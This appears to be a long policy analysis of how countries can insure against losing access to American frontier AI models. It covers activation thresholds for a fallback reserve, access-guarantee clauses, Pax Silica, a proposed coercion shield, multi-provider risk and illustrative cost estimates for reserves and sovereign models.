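- At the early warning level, there is concrete, serious and reliable information that supplies may deteriorate significantly.
- At the alert level, supplies have deteriorated significantly, but the market can still manage.
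- At the emergency level, the market has done what it can and there is still too little gas, so the government has to step in, in particular to protect households and other protected customers.

Each country must state in its emergency plan who declares each level and how. Under the regulation's template, it also lists any indicators the government uses.

Germany declared an early warning on 30 March 2022, while Russia was demanding payment in roubles. It moved to the alert level on 23 June, about a week after Russia sharply cut deliveries through its main pipeline. It never declared an emergency, the highest level, even when the pipeline stopped, because companies found other supplies and used less gas. Germany would have gone straight to the emergency level if the trigger had been based only on the volume of Russian gas.

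The thresholds for AI should probably follow the gas rules, since losing a model matters much less if a ministry can use another. The equivalent of a gas emergency would come when the substitutes could not serve everyone and the government had to decide whose requests to answer first. The early warning level is also worth copying. A credible threat, or an explicit demand tied to access, would be enough for the government to put operators on call and check that the stored weights still load.

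### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

Under the European Union's Anti-Coercion Instrument, *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), economic coercion exists when another country applies or threatens a measure affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act. The EU's response can include trade restrictions.

Trump's August 2025 threat to restrict chip exports to countries with digital taxes closely fits this definition, but the June 2026 shutdown does not, because it came with no demand. The law also requires officials to consider whether the other country has a legitimate, internationally recognised concern, and preventing cyberattacks might well be one.

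The full procedure could take well over a year, although each step can go faster in urgent cases. The European Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case. The Council, which represents the national governments, then has eight to ten weeks to decide whether coercion exists. It needs a qualified majority, which the German Marshall Fund's *The EU’s Anti Coercion Instrument* gives as 55 percent of member states with 65 percent of the population. The Commission can take about six more months to assess whether a response is justified, and the response normally starts up to three months after that.

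Threats can come and go much more quickly. On 17 January 2026 Trump announced extra tariffs from 1 February on eight European countries that opposed an American takeover of Greenland. He suspended the plan four days later, as the French Senate's *L'instrument anti-coercition, un bazooka commercial difficile à manier* (2026) recounts.

The EU has not yet used the instrument. Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026), in *Europe needs new trade tools*, attribute this to a lack of political agreement, since the legal powers already exist. Schaupp develops the point in GTPO's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, which counts 27 publicly documented cases of coercion against EU members since 2016. The broadest case involved seven countries, but using the instrument requires 15 to vote in favour. Twelve members appear in none of the cases. They may support a victim out of solidarity, but they would risk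 retaliation over coercion that didn't harm them.

He would require the Commission to open an examination when published indicators are met, and would let it decide whether coercion has occurred. Governments would get more control as the process approached countermeasures. The proposal suits an AI fallback even better than it suits trade. Trade countermeasures hurt another country and invite retaliation, so governments reasonably want to vote on them. Running a downloaded model harms no other country, and a hospital needs it whatever the motive for the cut-off. A coalition can therefore activate its fallback first and debate later whether the cut-off was coercion.

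### When activation is worth its cost

Let *q* be the probability that a cut-off will last, *D* the damage from waiting and *A* the cost of activation. A government should activate its reserve when

*q* × *D* > *A*

The prepared country from the earlier example loses €10 million a day without its foreign model and €1.5 million a day with a substitute in place, so the reserve saves it €8.5 million a day. Waiting two more weeks during a long cut-off therefore costs it €119 million. If activating the reserve costs €60 million, mostly for interrupted research, retesting and switching back, the country should activate it when it thinks there is at least an even chance that the cut-off will last.

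That chance rises the longer a cut-off lasts. Suppose that out of 100 cut-offs, 20 last for months and 80 are short, and that half of the remaining short ones end every two days. On the first day, *q* is 20 percent and the expected damage is about €24 million, too little to justify activation. After four days, 20 short cut-offs remain alongside the 20 long ones, so *q* is 50 percent. After six days, *q* is 67 percent and the expected damage of €79 million clearly exceeds the cost.

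Waiting longer means fewer false alarms but later responses. The table assumes that short cut-offs end before the reserve has saved anything.

| Days before activation | False alarms per 100 cut-offs | Loss from waiting in a long cut-off | Average cost per cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | None | €60 million |
| 2 | 40 | €17 million | €39 million |
| 4 | 20 | €34 million | €31 million |
| 7 | 7 | €60 million | €28 million |
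| 14 | Fewer than 1 | €119 million | €36 million |
| 30 | None | €255 million | €63 million |

The average cost includes €60 million for every activation, including false alarms. It is lowest when the government waits about a week, but any wait from four to ten days costs nearly the same, so the threshold doesn't need to be very precise. A government that never has a false alarm is probably waiting too long. Waiting a month costs more on average than activating the reserve on the first day every time.

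All of these inputs are invented, and *q* is especially hard to estimate because there have been so few cut-offs. The best clue to it is often the cause of the cut-off. A technical failure will probably be over within a day, but a government order may have no end date. Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* records that Washington did not announce the June order as temporary. A government can lower *A* by rehearsing the switch in advance, which makes it reasonable to switch earlier.

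### Three levels of response

The same rule gives very different thresholds for different responses, because *A* ranges from almost nothing to the price of a large computing cluster. The numbers in this table are only illustrative.

| Level | Threshold | Who decides | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Switch providers | A model stops answering for an hour or fails its regular tests | Each service's own staff | A few hours of worse answers |
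| 2. Run the reserve | Services that 5 percent of the population depend on have had no adequate substitute for five days, or will predictably have none | An independent agency, unless ministers block it within 48 hours | Interrupted research, retesting and switching back |
| 3. Start building a replacement | The loss will probably outlast the building work, and neither other providers nor the reserve can do an essential task | Ministers, with parliament's approval | Chips and staff tied up for many months |

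The words "predictably have none" are modelled on the oil treaty, which also covers losses that members can reasonably expect. If an order withdraws every American model and no provider elsewhere has spare capacity, the agency shouldn't have to wait five days to confirm the loss.

The agency needs to be chosen carefully because some candidates could have conflicts of interest. The UK's AI Security Institute has the expertise, but it depends on American companies for early access to their models and might hesitate to annoy them. A domestic AI company would earn money from every activation, which would give it an incentive to activate the fallback too readily.

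At level three, *q* is the chance that the cut-off will outlast the building work. Switzerland's Apertus programme took 21 months, so a similar model would not help if the cut-off ended after a year. Ministers can limit the damage from a mistake by building in stages. They could hire a team and collect data first, and commit the chips only if access had not returned a few months later.

### The levels applied to three cases

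For most users, the June 2026 shutdown would have reached level one, since they could switch to Opus 4.8 without using a reserve. A rule that counted days since the order would have activated the reserve after a week, costing €60 million in the example for almost no benefit. A rule that counts only days when users have no substitute avoids this mistake. The government should still have declared an early warning, because nobody knew whether a second order would withdraw Anthropic's other models or those of its competitors.

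Some security teams that had used Mythos had no equally good alternative. An open-weight model from the reserve would have been weaker than Opus 4.8 or the other American models they could buy, so activating level two would have helped them little. If the order had covered every American provider, the same threshold would have activated the reserve within five days, about two weeks before access returned.

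The **UK AI Security Institute episode** would not have reached any level, because no essential service stopped. A second provider could not have helped, since the White House's request covered both OpenAI and Anthropic. A reserve could not have helped either, because Britain cannot learn what the next Claude will do by testing a Chinese model. Britain needed to persuade Washington, and it did. The episode should still go into a running record of delays, because three or four like it would show a pattern.

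The hypothetical **permanent six-month delay** is harder to classify because no service stops. The country still gets every American model, but six months after similar US users do. In early December the best open-weight model was about three months behind the frontier, so a country could get a better general-purpose model from its reserve than from its American supplier. Level two would be worthwhile for work in which that three-month advantage matters.

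The amount of such work is disputed. Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that firms with inferior AI risk losing out to rivals with stronger systems, and points to financial traders who spend heavily to gain microseconds. Trading is an extreme case, since the fastest firm can take the whole profit. The hospital in Lisbon does not compete in that way and could reasonably keep its older American model, at least for patient notes.

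The reserve wouldn't help in cyber defence, because open-weight models are also six to seven months behind in that field. The delay would therefore reach level three only in cyber defence, where it would last and nothing the country already had would fill the gap. Even with the threshold met, building a new national model might still not be sensible, because it would have to be less than six months behind the best American ones, which no middle power has managed. Ministers would have to multiply *D* by the chance that the project succeeds, and they might get more from training an existing open-weight model further for defensive work.

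A sender would probably lengthen the delay to six months gradually. A government could track the trend by averaging the delay over, say, the last four major releases, and set its early warning at two or three months.

### Public or secret thresholds

Publishing a threshold can deter a sender, because the sender then knows that a cut-off beyond that threshold will bring in a substitute and its companies will lose customers. It also makes backing down embarrassing for the government that published the threshold. But the sender also learns how far it can go. If a coalition announces that it will respond to a six-month delay, Washington can impose a five-month delay and expect no response.

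NATO has partly avoided this problem in its policy on cyberattacks. It has said since 2014 that a cyberattack could lead it to invoke Article 5, but it decides case by case and has never said how serious the attack must be. In 2021 it added that the combined effect of several malicious cyber activities might also qualify. A potential attacker therefore can't be sure how far it can go, even in small steps, before NATO invokes Article 5.

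This ambiguity suits level three, where a few ministers make the decision and have months to do it. It would not suit level one, because thousands of hospital and tax office employees need to know when to change models. Secrecy would work almost as badly at level two, because the agency, the data centres and several allied governments would all have to know the number, and somebody would probably leak it.

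Publishing the first two thresholds also gives a sender little advantage. If it stays just below them, essential services keep working or are interrupted only briefly, which limits the pressure it can apply. The five-month delay is a bigger worry and arises mainly at level three. At that level, a government could publish what it measures and its running record of delays, but keep secret the threshold for starting a building programme.

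## Access guarantees and counter-leverage

A reserve would not have helped the UK AI Security Institute, whose testers needed the newest American models, and it could not make up for a long delay in cyber defence. In such cases a country needs continued access. It can ask the US government to promise this, or make sure that a cut-off would also hurt American companies. US allies asked for a promise within days of the June 2026 shutdown.

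### The "trusted partners" talks

On the sidelines of the G7 summit's opening dinner in Evian, France, delegates and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick discussed a possible exemption that would let a limited number of "trusted partners" use the American models despite the ban on foreigners. *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) cites a diplomat who said the partners could be countries or companies. A list of countries might include Portugal, for example, and all its hospitals, but a list of companies would probably consist of large banks and software firms.

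The G7 also pitched the partnership to the heads of AI companies (Rose, 2026, *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*), but no public scheme followed. The export order ended for everyone on 30 June, so exemptions were no longer needed, but access to Mythos still depended on the US government. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got Mythos 5 three months after the first partners did (Euronews, 2026, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*). At about the same time, Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.1, to some US organisations. Reiners wrote in October that US controls on frontier models had only tightened since the summit.

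Confusingly, the executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also uses the phrase "trusted partners", for organisations that get new models early. The order does not mention allies. It directs agencies to help protect American infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. It also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States, so a rural hospital might get help under the order but could not sue if it didn't.

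Even American companies have had trouble understanding the programme. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership as possibly among the most sought-after in corporate America. The White House finalised its framework for testing new models in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denied that the White House approves companies' AI releases. An ally may therefore not know whom to ask about access if a company says it is waiting for the government.

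The same order set up a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Allies might find this easier to join, because Washington can share a patch without giving anyone access to the model that found the flaw.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a US-led initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025, and 25 had signed by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). The initiative aims to give trusted partners access to "the full stack" of AI technology (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

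The European Union, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece joined Pax Silica on 23 June (RANE, 2026), while Fable was still switched off. The European Commission had confirmed with the State Department that the declaration was a political statement and not legally binding, according to Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*.

France lifted its objections after receiving informal guarantees that members would not have to copy US export controls, for example on Dutch chip-making machines. But Reiners reports that the EU received no guarantee, even an informal one, of access to American chips or models.

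The EU was in a weak position to hold out for more, because a threat to stay out would have been hard to believe. Several of its members had already moved towards joining on their own, and Germany, Italy and the Netherlands wanted the whole bloc to sign.

In November, the US tried to turn Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact. EU countries objected to vague definitions, the wording on superintelligence and the risk to their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). Japan, South Korea, Britain and others signed the resulting San Francisco Declaration. It commits them to protecting sensitive AI technology from hostile actors, according to a passage quoted by the Korean news site iNews24 (2026). It also sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's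 *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Allies are now promising to protect the technology, so they could use the working groups to negotiate access to it.

### What an enforceable guarantee would contain

Two days after the June order, the European Commission said that measures against AI risks should not discriminate against partners, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). Chatham House recommends formal intergovernmental agreements that guarantee access and state when either side may suspend it. The table lists four clauses based on these ideas, with invented numbers.

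| Clause | Possible terms | Effect in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | Users in the partner country get each model on the same day and terms as similar US users | Allied equivalents of the listed US organisations would have got Mythos 5 back on 26 June |
| Notice | 30 days, or 72 hours in an emergency | Three days to test a substitute |
| Conditions for suspension | Written reasons, limited grounds, expiry after 14 days unless renewed | Washington would have had to justify a renewal on 26 June |
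| Remedies | Fast arbitration and automatic compensation | Payment for each day of an improper cut-off |

Parity is probably the most valuable clause, because if the US government can only withdraw a model from foreign users by also withdrawing it from Americans, American customers will complain too, as they did in June. Parity would not have prevented the first two weeks of the shutdown, though, because nobody had access then.

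The United States would have good reason to resist the notice clause. If a jailbreak does help attackers, 72 hours' notice gives them three more days to use it. A compromise might allow officials to block dangerous cyber requests at once while the hospital's patient summaries continue. Providers would need to have built the filters for this beforehand.

Remedies are even harder to obtain, because trade treaties generally let a country suspend its obligations to protect its essential security, and the United States insists that only it can judge when its security is at stake. In December 2022, World Trade Organization panels ruled that national security did not justify American steel and aluminium tariffs. The United States rejected the rulings and appealed to the organization's Appellate Body, which had no judges because the United States had blocked new appointments.

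A remedy therefore has to work without the US government's cooperation. In the earlier example, a country loses €10 million a day when a cut-off begins, so eighteen days without a substitute would cost up to €180 million. A provider could deposit that amount with a bank in the partner country and forfeit part of it for each day without service. The provider would charge for insuring the customer against the provider's own government, and it would have a direct reason to lobby for the cut-off to end quickly. If the example country is about the size of Portugal, covering the whole EU the same way would require a deposit of roughly €11 billion, which few providers could spare.

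How reliable a guarantee is also depends on who gives it, because a US president can usually drop an agreement that an earlier president made without Congress. Leicht considers the technology deal between Britain and the United States perhaps the closest so far to the broad access agreements he recommends, but it has stalled.

### What a company can promise

A contract between a Portuguese ministry and Anthropic binds only those two parties. If the US Commerce Department orders Anthropic to stop supplying the model, the company has to comply, whatever it has promised. Commercial contracts usually excuse a supplier that cannot perform because of a government order. Without that exception, the ministry could claim damages but would still be without the model.

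However, companies can promise to resist orders to suspend service. In April 2025 Microsoft said it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend cloud operations in Europe. According to CSIS, it also promised to store backups in Switzerland and provide access to relevant data and code. A company would ordinarily have to obey the order while the court considered the case, so the backup may be worth more to customers than the lawsuit. For a frontier model, the equivalent of the code would be the weights. The provider would have to store them abroad before any export order, because sending them afterwards would probably violate the order.

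Leicht separates three risks for importers: a supplier may raise prices, ration service or cut it off. A contract can help with the first two by capping prices and reserving capacity. He warns that suppliers can still claim a shortage falls outside the contract's terms, as oil exporters have done, and that no country can entirely avoid the risk of a cut-off. A good contract is still worth having because most interruptions have ordinary commercial or technical causes.

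### Data centres in exchange for access

A country can also host data centres that American companies need and ask in return for commercial parity, meaning the same models at the same time and price as American customers. Leicht calls this a compute-for-access deal. The companies then have money at stake in the country and a reason to defend its access in Washington. In an interview with Reed (2026), Leicht says this kind of integration creates "some minimal mutual dependency".

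Leicht's estimates for a joint allied cluster come to about $50 billion per gigawatt of data-centre power, including chips. A company that has to recover that over five years loses about $27 million for each day a one-gigawatt site stands idle. Portugal might be able to attract such a site, since Leicht lists Iberia's renewable power among the energy sources available for new data centres.

Chatham House cites the United Arab Emirates as a country that negotiated well. The Emirates offered money, energy and a useful location, and became the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American programme to build AI data centres. In return they got investment and access to advanced models. But the June order made no exception for them.

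Hosting may also deepen the dependence it is meant to offset. The American operator could still lock Portuguese users out remotely, and local suppliers and workers whose income depends on the site would want good relations with Washington, as Hirschman's Bulgarian farmers did with Germany. Critics of Pax Silica similarly complain that it locks Europe into an American-defined set of technologies, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact*.

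ICLE's *Europe Should Build AI Leverage, Not an AI Wall*, by contrast, supports joining Pax Silica and argues that steering sensitive public work away from American providers could deprive Europe of the best AI where it matters most. The warning is fair for cyber defence, but it does not show that hosting brings leverage.

Whether hosting a foreign company's data centre gives a country leverage depends partly on timing. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon observed that foreign companies lose bargaining power once they have built a mine or an oil field, because they cannot take it home. A data centre also stays where it is, but its chips become outdated within a few years, and the replacements are subject to US export rules. The host would therefore have most leverage soon after construction, and less as the chips aged.

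The terms of a data-centre deal can reduce the risk. Leicht recommends that countries avoid deals that tie them to one provider's models. A host could also insist on owning part of the computing capacity and training local staff to run it. In June Austria went further and urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*). More Anthropic servers in Vienna would offer little protection against a US export order. Moving the company itself might offer more, but Washington could try to stop it from taking the model weights.

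### The coercion shield

Leicht proposes a counter-threat for a more ambitious purpose, protecting an attempt by allied countries to build their own frontier model. They would need huge numbers of Nvidia chips, and the United States could block the sale. Under his "coercion shield", the allies would threaten to respond by withholding things that American AI companies need. These include raw materials and the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns on chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. If East Asian countries joined, the allies could also withhold memory chips.

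Leicht aims the threat partly at Nvidia, which needs these inputs, wants a wide range of customers and has far more influence with the administration than Anthropic does. He expects Nvidia to argue for continued sales. The coalition would also be asking Washington only to tolerate a project that it probably didn't take seriously.

China used this kind of leverage successfully in 2025. In April it began requiring export licences for several rare earths and the magnets made from them, and in May a shortage of magnets stopped a Ford plant in Chicago for a week. The United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China in late May, then lifted the restriction in early July as part of a deal to resume rare-earth shipments.

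A shortage of EUV machines would take much longer to hurt the United States. ASML would lose sales on the first day, but the machines it had already delivered would keep working. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, would be affected mainly when it tried to expand, perhaps a year or more later. ASML could do damage sooner by refusing to maintain the installed machines, but TSMC would then make fewer chips for everyone, including the coalition, which is trying to buy them. The US government could also retaliate against ASML, which makes parts of its EUV light source in San Diego.

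Withholding memory would hurt Nvidia sooner, because South Korean firms make most of the specialised memory that its AI chips need. But Leicht thinks South Korea, Japan and Britain are unlikely to be reliable members of the coalition, partly because they need American security guarantees. He expects the EU, Canada and Australia to form its core, which would leave the coalition with EUV machines as its main source of leverage.

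The coalition might not hold together. Leicht expects the United States to offer individual members data-centre investment or exemptions from export controls if they leave. To prevent this, he proposes that members commit money and staff irrevocably. Such commitments would work less well for chip-making machines, because the Dutch government licenses their export and could resume sales overnight. Since no other country makes EUV machines, that part of the shield would depend almost entirely on one government, which was among the firmest supporters of joining Pax Silica. The other members would at least have to compensate ASML for its lost sales.

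The threat might also work only once. In July 2019 Japan tightened controls on exports to South Korea of three chemicals used to make chips and screens. Korean chipmakers kept producing, found other suppliers and bought more from Korean firms. Japan lifted the controls in 2023, but by then its share of the Korean market for one of the chemicals, hydrogen fluoride, had fallen sharply. Cutting off EUV machines would give the United States similar reasons to develop its own, although this would take far longer than replacing a chemical.

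Leicht acknowledges that the shield uses some of the coalition's best leverage to protect the project, when the coalition could have used that leverage to secure access to American models. The shield would also be little help in a sudden cut-off, because an eighteen-day shutdown would be over long before a shortage of EUV machines had any effect.

Countries can also lose leverage when foreign companies buy their AI companies. Chatham House regards Google's 2014 purchase of the British AI company DeepMind as a major strategic loss for Britain, and wants governments to be able to block such takeovers.

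### Several providers under one government

Using several models is a much cheaper form of protection. Ito (2026) argues in *Access, not ownership, key to AI sovereignty outside US* that this deters coercion, because restricting one model achieves little if users can switch to another. Ito has a commercial interest in the argument, since he co-founded Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that develops ways of combining models, but the argument fits the earlier bargaining model.

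But it assumes that the models don't all become unavailable together. Suppose that in a given year each provider has a 5 percent chance of failing for its own reasons, and there is a 4 percent chance of a US order covering every American provider. If losses in the same year overlap, the chance of losing access to all the models is as follows.

| Providers | Chance of losing all of them in a year |
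|---|---|
| One American | 8.8% |
| Two American | 4.2% |
| Three American | 4.0% |
| One American and one French | 0.4% |

A second American provider removes nearly all the risk of an ordinary failure, and a third adds almost no further protection. No number of American providers can reduce the total risk below 4 percent, because a restriction could apply to all of them at once. That risk is real, since the White House has asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to limit access to new models. Adding the French provider reduces the total risk much more than adding another American one, although its model may be weaker and it also needs American chips.

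Using providers from several countries has its own drawbacks. Chatham House warns that it requires skilled staff to make the systems work together, and that the United States, China and Europe might all become suspicious of a country that buys from all of them. It thinks the approach suits countries such as Japan and Singapore, which have the necessary expertise.

Chatham House recommends "informed dependence" for countries that prefer to rely on one superpower. It says they should write down what each side owes the other, watch for changes in the risk, and keep enough technical staff to leave the arrangement if the terms get worse. A ministry in Lisbon, for example, would need to know which of its services use American models and which of those services it could move elsewhere.

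Aligning with a superpower can make it harder to leave, because the superpower may bar its partners from using a rival's technology. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so a country negotiating an access agreement with Washington should check that the agreement lets it keep and run them. Otherwise, it may give up its fallback in exchange for a promise it can't enforce.

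## How much fallback capacity is worth paying for

A fallback is a form of insurance, so a government can compare its price with the losses it would prevent. It is worth buying if

yearly cost < (chance of a cut-off per year × its length in years × yearly loss avoided) + peacetime benefits + deterrent value

The loss avoided is the cost of a cut-off without the reserve minus its cost with the reserve. An economy about the size of the European Union's produces €18 trillion a year, or €4.5 trillion every three months. Suppose the chance of a three-month cut-off is 5 percent each year, and the reserve would avoid a loss of 0.5 percent of output during that time. The reserve would then save €22.5 billion in a cut-off, which makes the expected saving about €1.1 billion a year.

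These inputs are illustrative, and the table shows what happens when they change.

| Input (starting value) | Low value | Spending justified | High value | Spending justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance per year (5%) | 1% | €0.2 billion | 20% | €4.5 billion |
| Length (three months) | 18 days | €0.2 billion | One year | €4.5 billion |
| Loss avoided (0.5% of output) | 0.1% | €0.2 billion | 2% | €4.5 billion |
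| All three together | All low | €9 million | All high | €72 billion |

The formula multiplies its inputs, so moderate disagreements about each one compound into a large disagreement about the budget. Someone who picks all the high values would spend about 8,000 times as much as someone who picks all the low ones.

The other two terms are harder to put numbers on. Peacetime benefits could be large if the reserve is made up of machines people already use. The European Union is offering €10 billion towards seven AI "gigafactories", very large data centres for AI, according to Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). If governments secured the right to take over some of those machines in an emergency, the reserve would add little expense beyond staff and testing, though it would occasionally interrupt normal use.

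Deterrence adds modestly to the value of a reserve. Suppose a cut-off costs 1 percent of output without a reserve and half that with one, and that having the reserve lowers the yearly chance of a cut-off from 5 to 4 percent. The lower chance raises the reserve's value from €1.1 billion to €1.35 billion a year. The reserve would be worth more if it also spared governments from making concessions under threat, but nobody can measure that benefit.

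### Adopting foreign AI and holding little in reserve

In *The smart second mover* (July 2025), Luis Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo argued that building a sovereign European model would be a costly mistake, because nobody knew which part of the AI industry would make the money and Europe's energy costs were two to three times America's. But Europe had a huge market and strong industries that could use AI, so they wanted it to adopt AI quickly and to make providers offer standard interfaces that let customers switch easily. Easy switching would also be cheap insurance against a cut-off, because a company that can change providers to save money can also change when it loses access to one.

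Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue in *Three theses on AI value capture* that a better model often adds little. In their example, a tax authority using a newer model to look for fraud might spot more anomalies, but officials would still have to justify every adverse decision legally, and taxpayers could still appeal. The United States spent $27 billion from 2009 on digitising hospital records, yet more than a decade later doctors spent about half the day completing those records and a quarter of it with patients.

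The United States Studies Centre, a think tank in Sydney, makes a different case against an Australian frontier model. It thinks the best models do matter, at least for national security, but that Australia could not build one. France, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea, India and Switzerland have invested billions in domestic AI without matching the leading American or Chinese models. The Centre would rather Australia spent its money on critical minerals, data centres and specialised datasets, and pressed Washington to give trusted allies priority access.

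Jacob Helberg, the State Department official behind Pax Silica, gives the US government's version of this advice in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*. He warns of "synchronized mediocrity", in which forty governments each subsidise a copy of last year's technology in a market too small to support it. He points out that the United States had no national champion in 5G mobile networks, bought the equipment from trusted allies and concentrated on the software and services that run over those networks.

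The 5G example supports specialisation, but the US government still kept the Chinese manufacturer Huawei out of American networks for security reasons. It could choose between several allied companies whose equipment keeps working once installed, a choice that allies buying hosted frontier AI don't have.

Helberg published his essay on 23 June, while Fable was still switched off. Consensus Drift's *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* notes that neither he nor Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, explains how partners can be sure their access will last. It adds that Helberg borrows his reasoning from advice to start-ups on escaping competition. But a government may have good reason to build something that will never make a profit, such as a fallback for when its normal supply stops.

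A reserve also becomes more valuable as a country adopts more AI, as Garicano advises. If AI's share of costs in the economy doubles, the estimated loss from a cut-off doubles under the loss formula, and the insurance test justifies spending twice as much on a reserve.

### A modest reserve

The best argument for the reserve that Ward-Jackson and McBride propose is that its staff would also be useful in normal times. Woodward and Rogoyski reach a similar position by considering what the alternatives would cost. They cite a 2024 estimate that the cost of training a leading model rises 2 to 3.5 times every year. At that rate, if a leading model costs €1 billion to train today, one would cost between €16 billion and €150 billion in four years. They would concentrate instead on running models, controlling data and deciding how to deploy models, which are within reach of a mid-sized country.

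According to the University of Surrey, another recommendation is to include the loss of frontier AI in national risk registers and procurement terms. This would cost almost nothing and would force ministries to estimate the inputs for the insurance test.

The European Union has about 42 times Portugal's population, so scaling up the earlier chip estimates for Portugal gives a rough hardware cost for the whole union. Leicht's estimates for a much larger project imply a cost of up to $100,000 per chip, including the data centre. The figures below spread this cost over five years and exclude staff and electricity.

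| Who can use the reserve | Chips | Hardware cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Essential services | 2,900–12,000 | €50–200 million |
| Most of the public sector | 29,000–118,000 | €0.5–2.1 billion |

The illustrative €1.1 billion would cover most of this range, but only if the reserve avoided a loss of 0.5 percent of output. A reserve that serves only public employees is unlikely to do that, since much of the damage would fall on private firms. If it avoided a loss of 0.1 percent, the test would justify about €225 million a year. That would pay for the essential services, though at the upper estimate it would leave little for staff, and it would not be enough to cover most of the public sector. The case is therefore strongest for a small reserve limited to essential services.

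### A domestic model behind the frontier

The Strategist published the Australian case for going further on 1 July, the day Fable came back. It concedes that a national model would always trail the leaders, but argues that with one, a cut-off would inconvenience a country rather than incapacitate it. Under the proposal, Australia would take a large enough stake in a local developer to keep the model's weights and the company's decisions onshore, and the federal government would be the main customer. Agencies with the most sensitive data would have to use the model on Australian servers. The precedent is Mistral, which three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded in France in 2023 and built into Europe's most valuable AI company within two years.

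By May 2026 Garicano and Saa-Requejo had also come to support a model behind the frontier, but they want middle powers to pay for it jointly. It would be open-weight and "one or two tiers" behind the leaders. It would keep prices down by giving customers an alternative, and it would protect its sponsors if governments rationed access to AI or used that access as a weapon. They think this is affordable because private investors put $286 billion into American AI in 2025 and only $12.4 billion into Chinese AI. That comparison understates the cost of following the leaders, because private investment figures leave out state support and much of what large technology companies spend from their own revenue.

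A reader objected in a comment under the essay that if competition between models is already fierce, Europe can benefit from the low prices without paying to compete. Garicano and Saa-Requejo would presumably answer that the competition may not last, and that an option has value even if nobody uses it.

Under the insurance test, a home-grown model is worth only what it adds to a downloaded one. It adds most if foreign developers stop publishing good weights and hosted access fails at about the same time. Suppose the chance of a cut-off is 5 percent a year, with a one in five chance that developers have stopped releasing good open weights by then. The combined chance is 1 percent a year, which justifies spending about €0.2 billion a year across the whole European Union, and less if an old downloaded model can still do much of the work. Australia's economy is about an eleventh as large, so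 the same assumptions justify only about €20 million a year there. To be worth funding, an Australian model would have to provide most of its value in normal times, through sales, skills or better handling of sensitive data.

### A frontier laboratory for $500 billion

Leicht thinks a country that truly needs sovereign AI needs a frontier model, and that nobody has honestly said what this would cost. He estimates about $500 billion over four years, which the allied coalition would pay mostly from public funds.

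| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced Nvidia chips and data centres with 5–6 gigawatts of power | $275–300 billion |
| Keeping voters on side, for example through cheaper electricity and payments to host regions | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Rented computing capacity and existing public supercomputers | $25 billion |
| Buying about half of the coalition's AI companies | $25 billion |
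| Power grids and energy | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI agents to help with research in the first 18 months | $3 billion |

Leicht calls the hardware figures informed guesses that should be right to within an order of magnitude. Some of his smaller figures don't quite add up. For example, he budgets $10 billion for about 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year each, which comes to $3–5 billion over four years. The difference is about 1 percent of the total.

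Much of the staff budget would pay for the knowledge of techniques that researchers bring with them from American laboratories. Leicht describes hiring these researchers as a more or less legal form of industrial espionage. He thinks it may soon stop providing this knowledge, because the laboratories are becoming more secretive and AI agents are doing more of the work. A coalition that waited to see whether access to foreign AI got worse might therefore find the project harder to start.

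The $500 billion is also far more than the cost of a training run. The US Studies Centre cites a forecast that a frontier run will cost over $1 billion by 2027. Leicht explains that a laboratory needs much more compute for experiments and for the AI agents that speed up its research. The governments would own the resulting company, which could be worth a great deal, so part of the money would be an investment.

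At about €110 billion a year, the project is very expensive as insurance alone. If a three-month cut-off happened every year and the laboratory prevented a loss of 0.5 percent of output during those months, that would justify spending only €22.5 billion a year. But if a cut-off lasted all year and the laboratory prevented a loss of 5 percent of output, a chance of about 12 percent a year would be enough to justify the full cost. Leicht has something like this second case in mind, where whoever owns frontier AI gains a decisive economic and military advantage.

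He still doubts that the coalition will form, concluding that "in the real world, none of this will happen." Some of the world's most fiscally cautious governments would have to risk their budgets and careers on what they regard as a speculative technical bet. Even if the coercion shield held off Washington, voters who dislike AI might turn against the project before it produced anything. He thinks a true frontier model would take perhaps two years, and its lead would then help for only about three months unless the laboratory could sell enough to pay for the next model.

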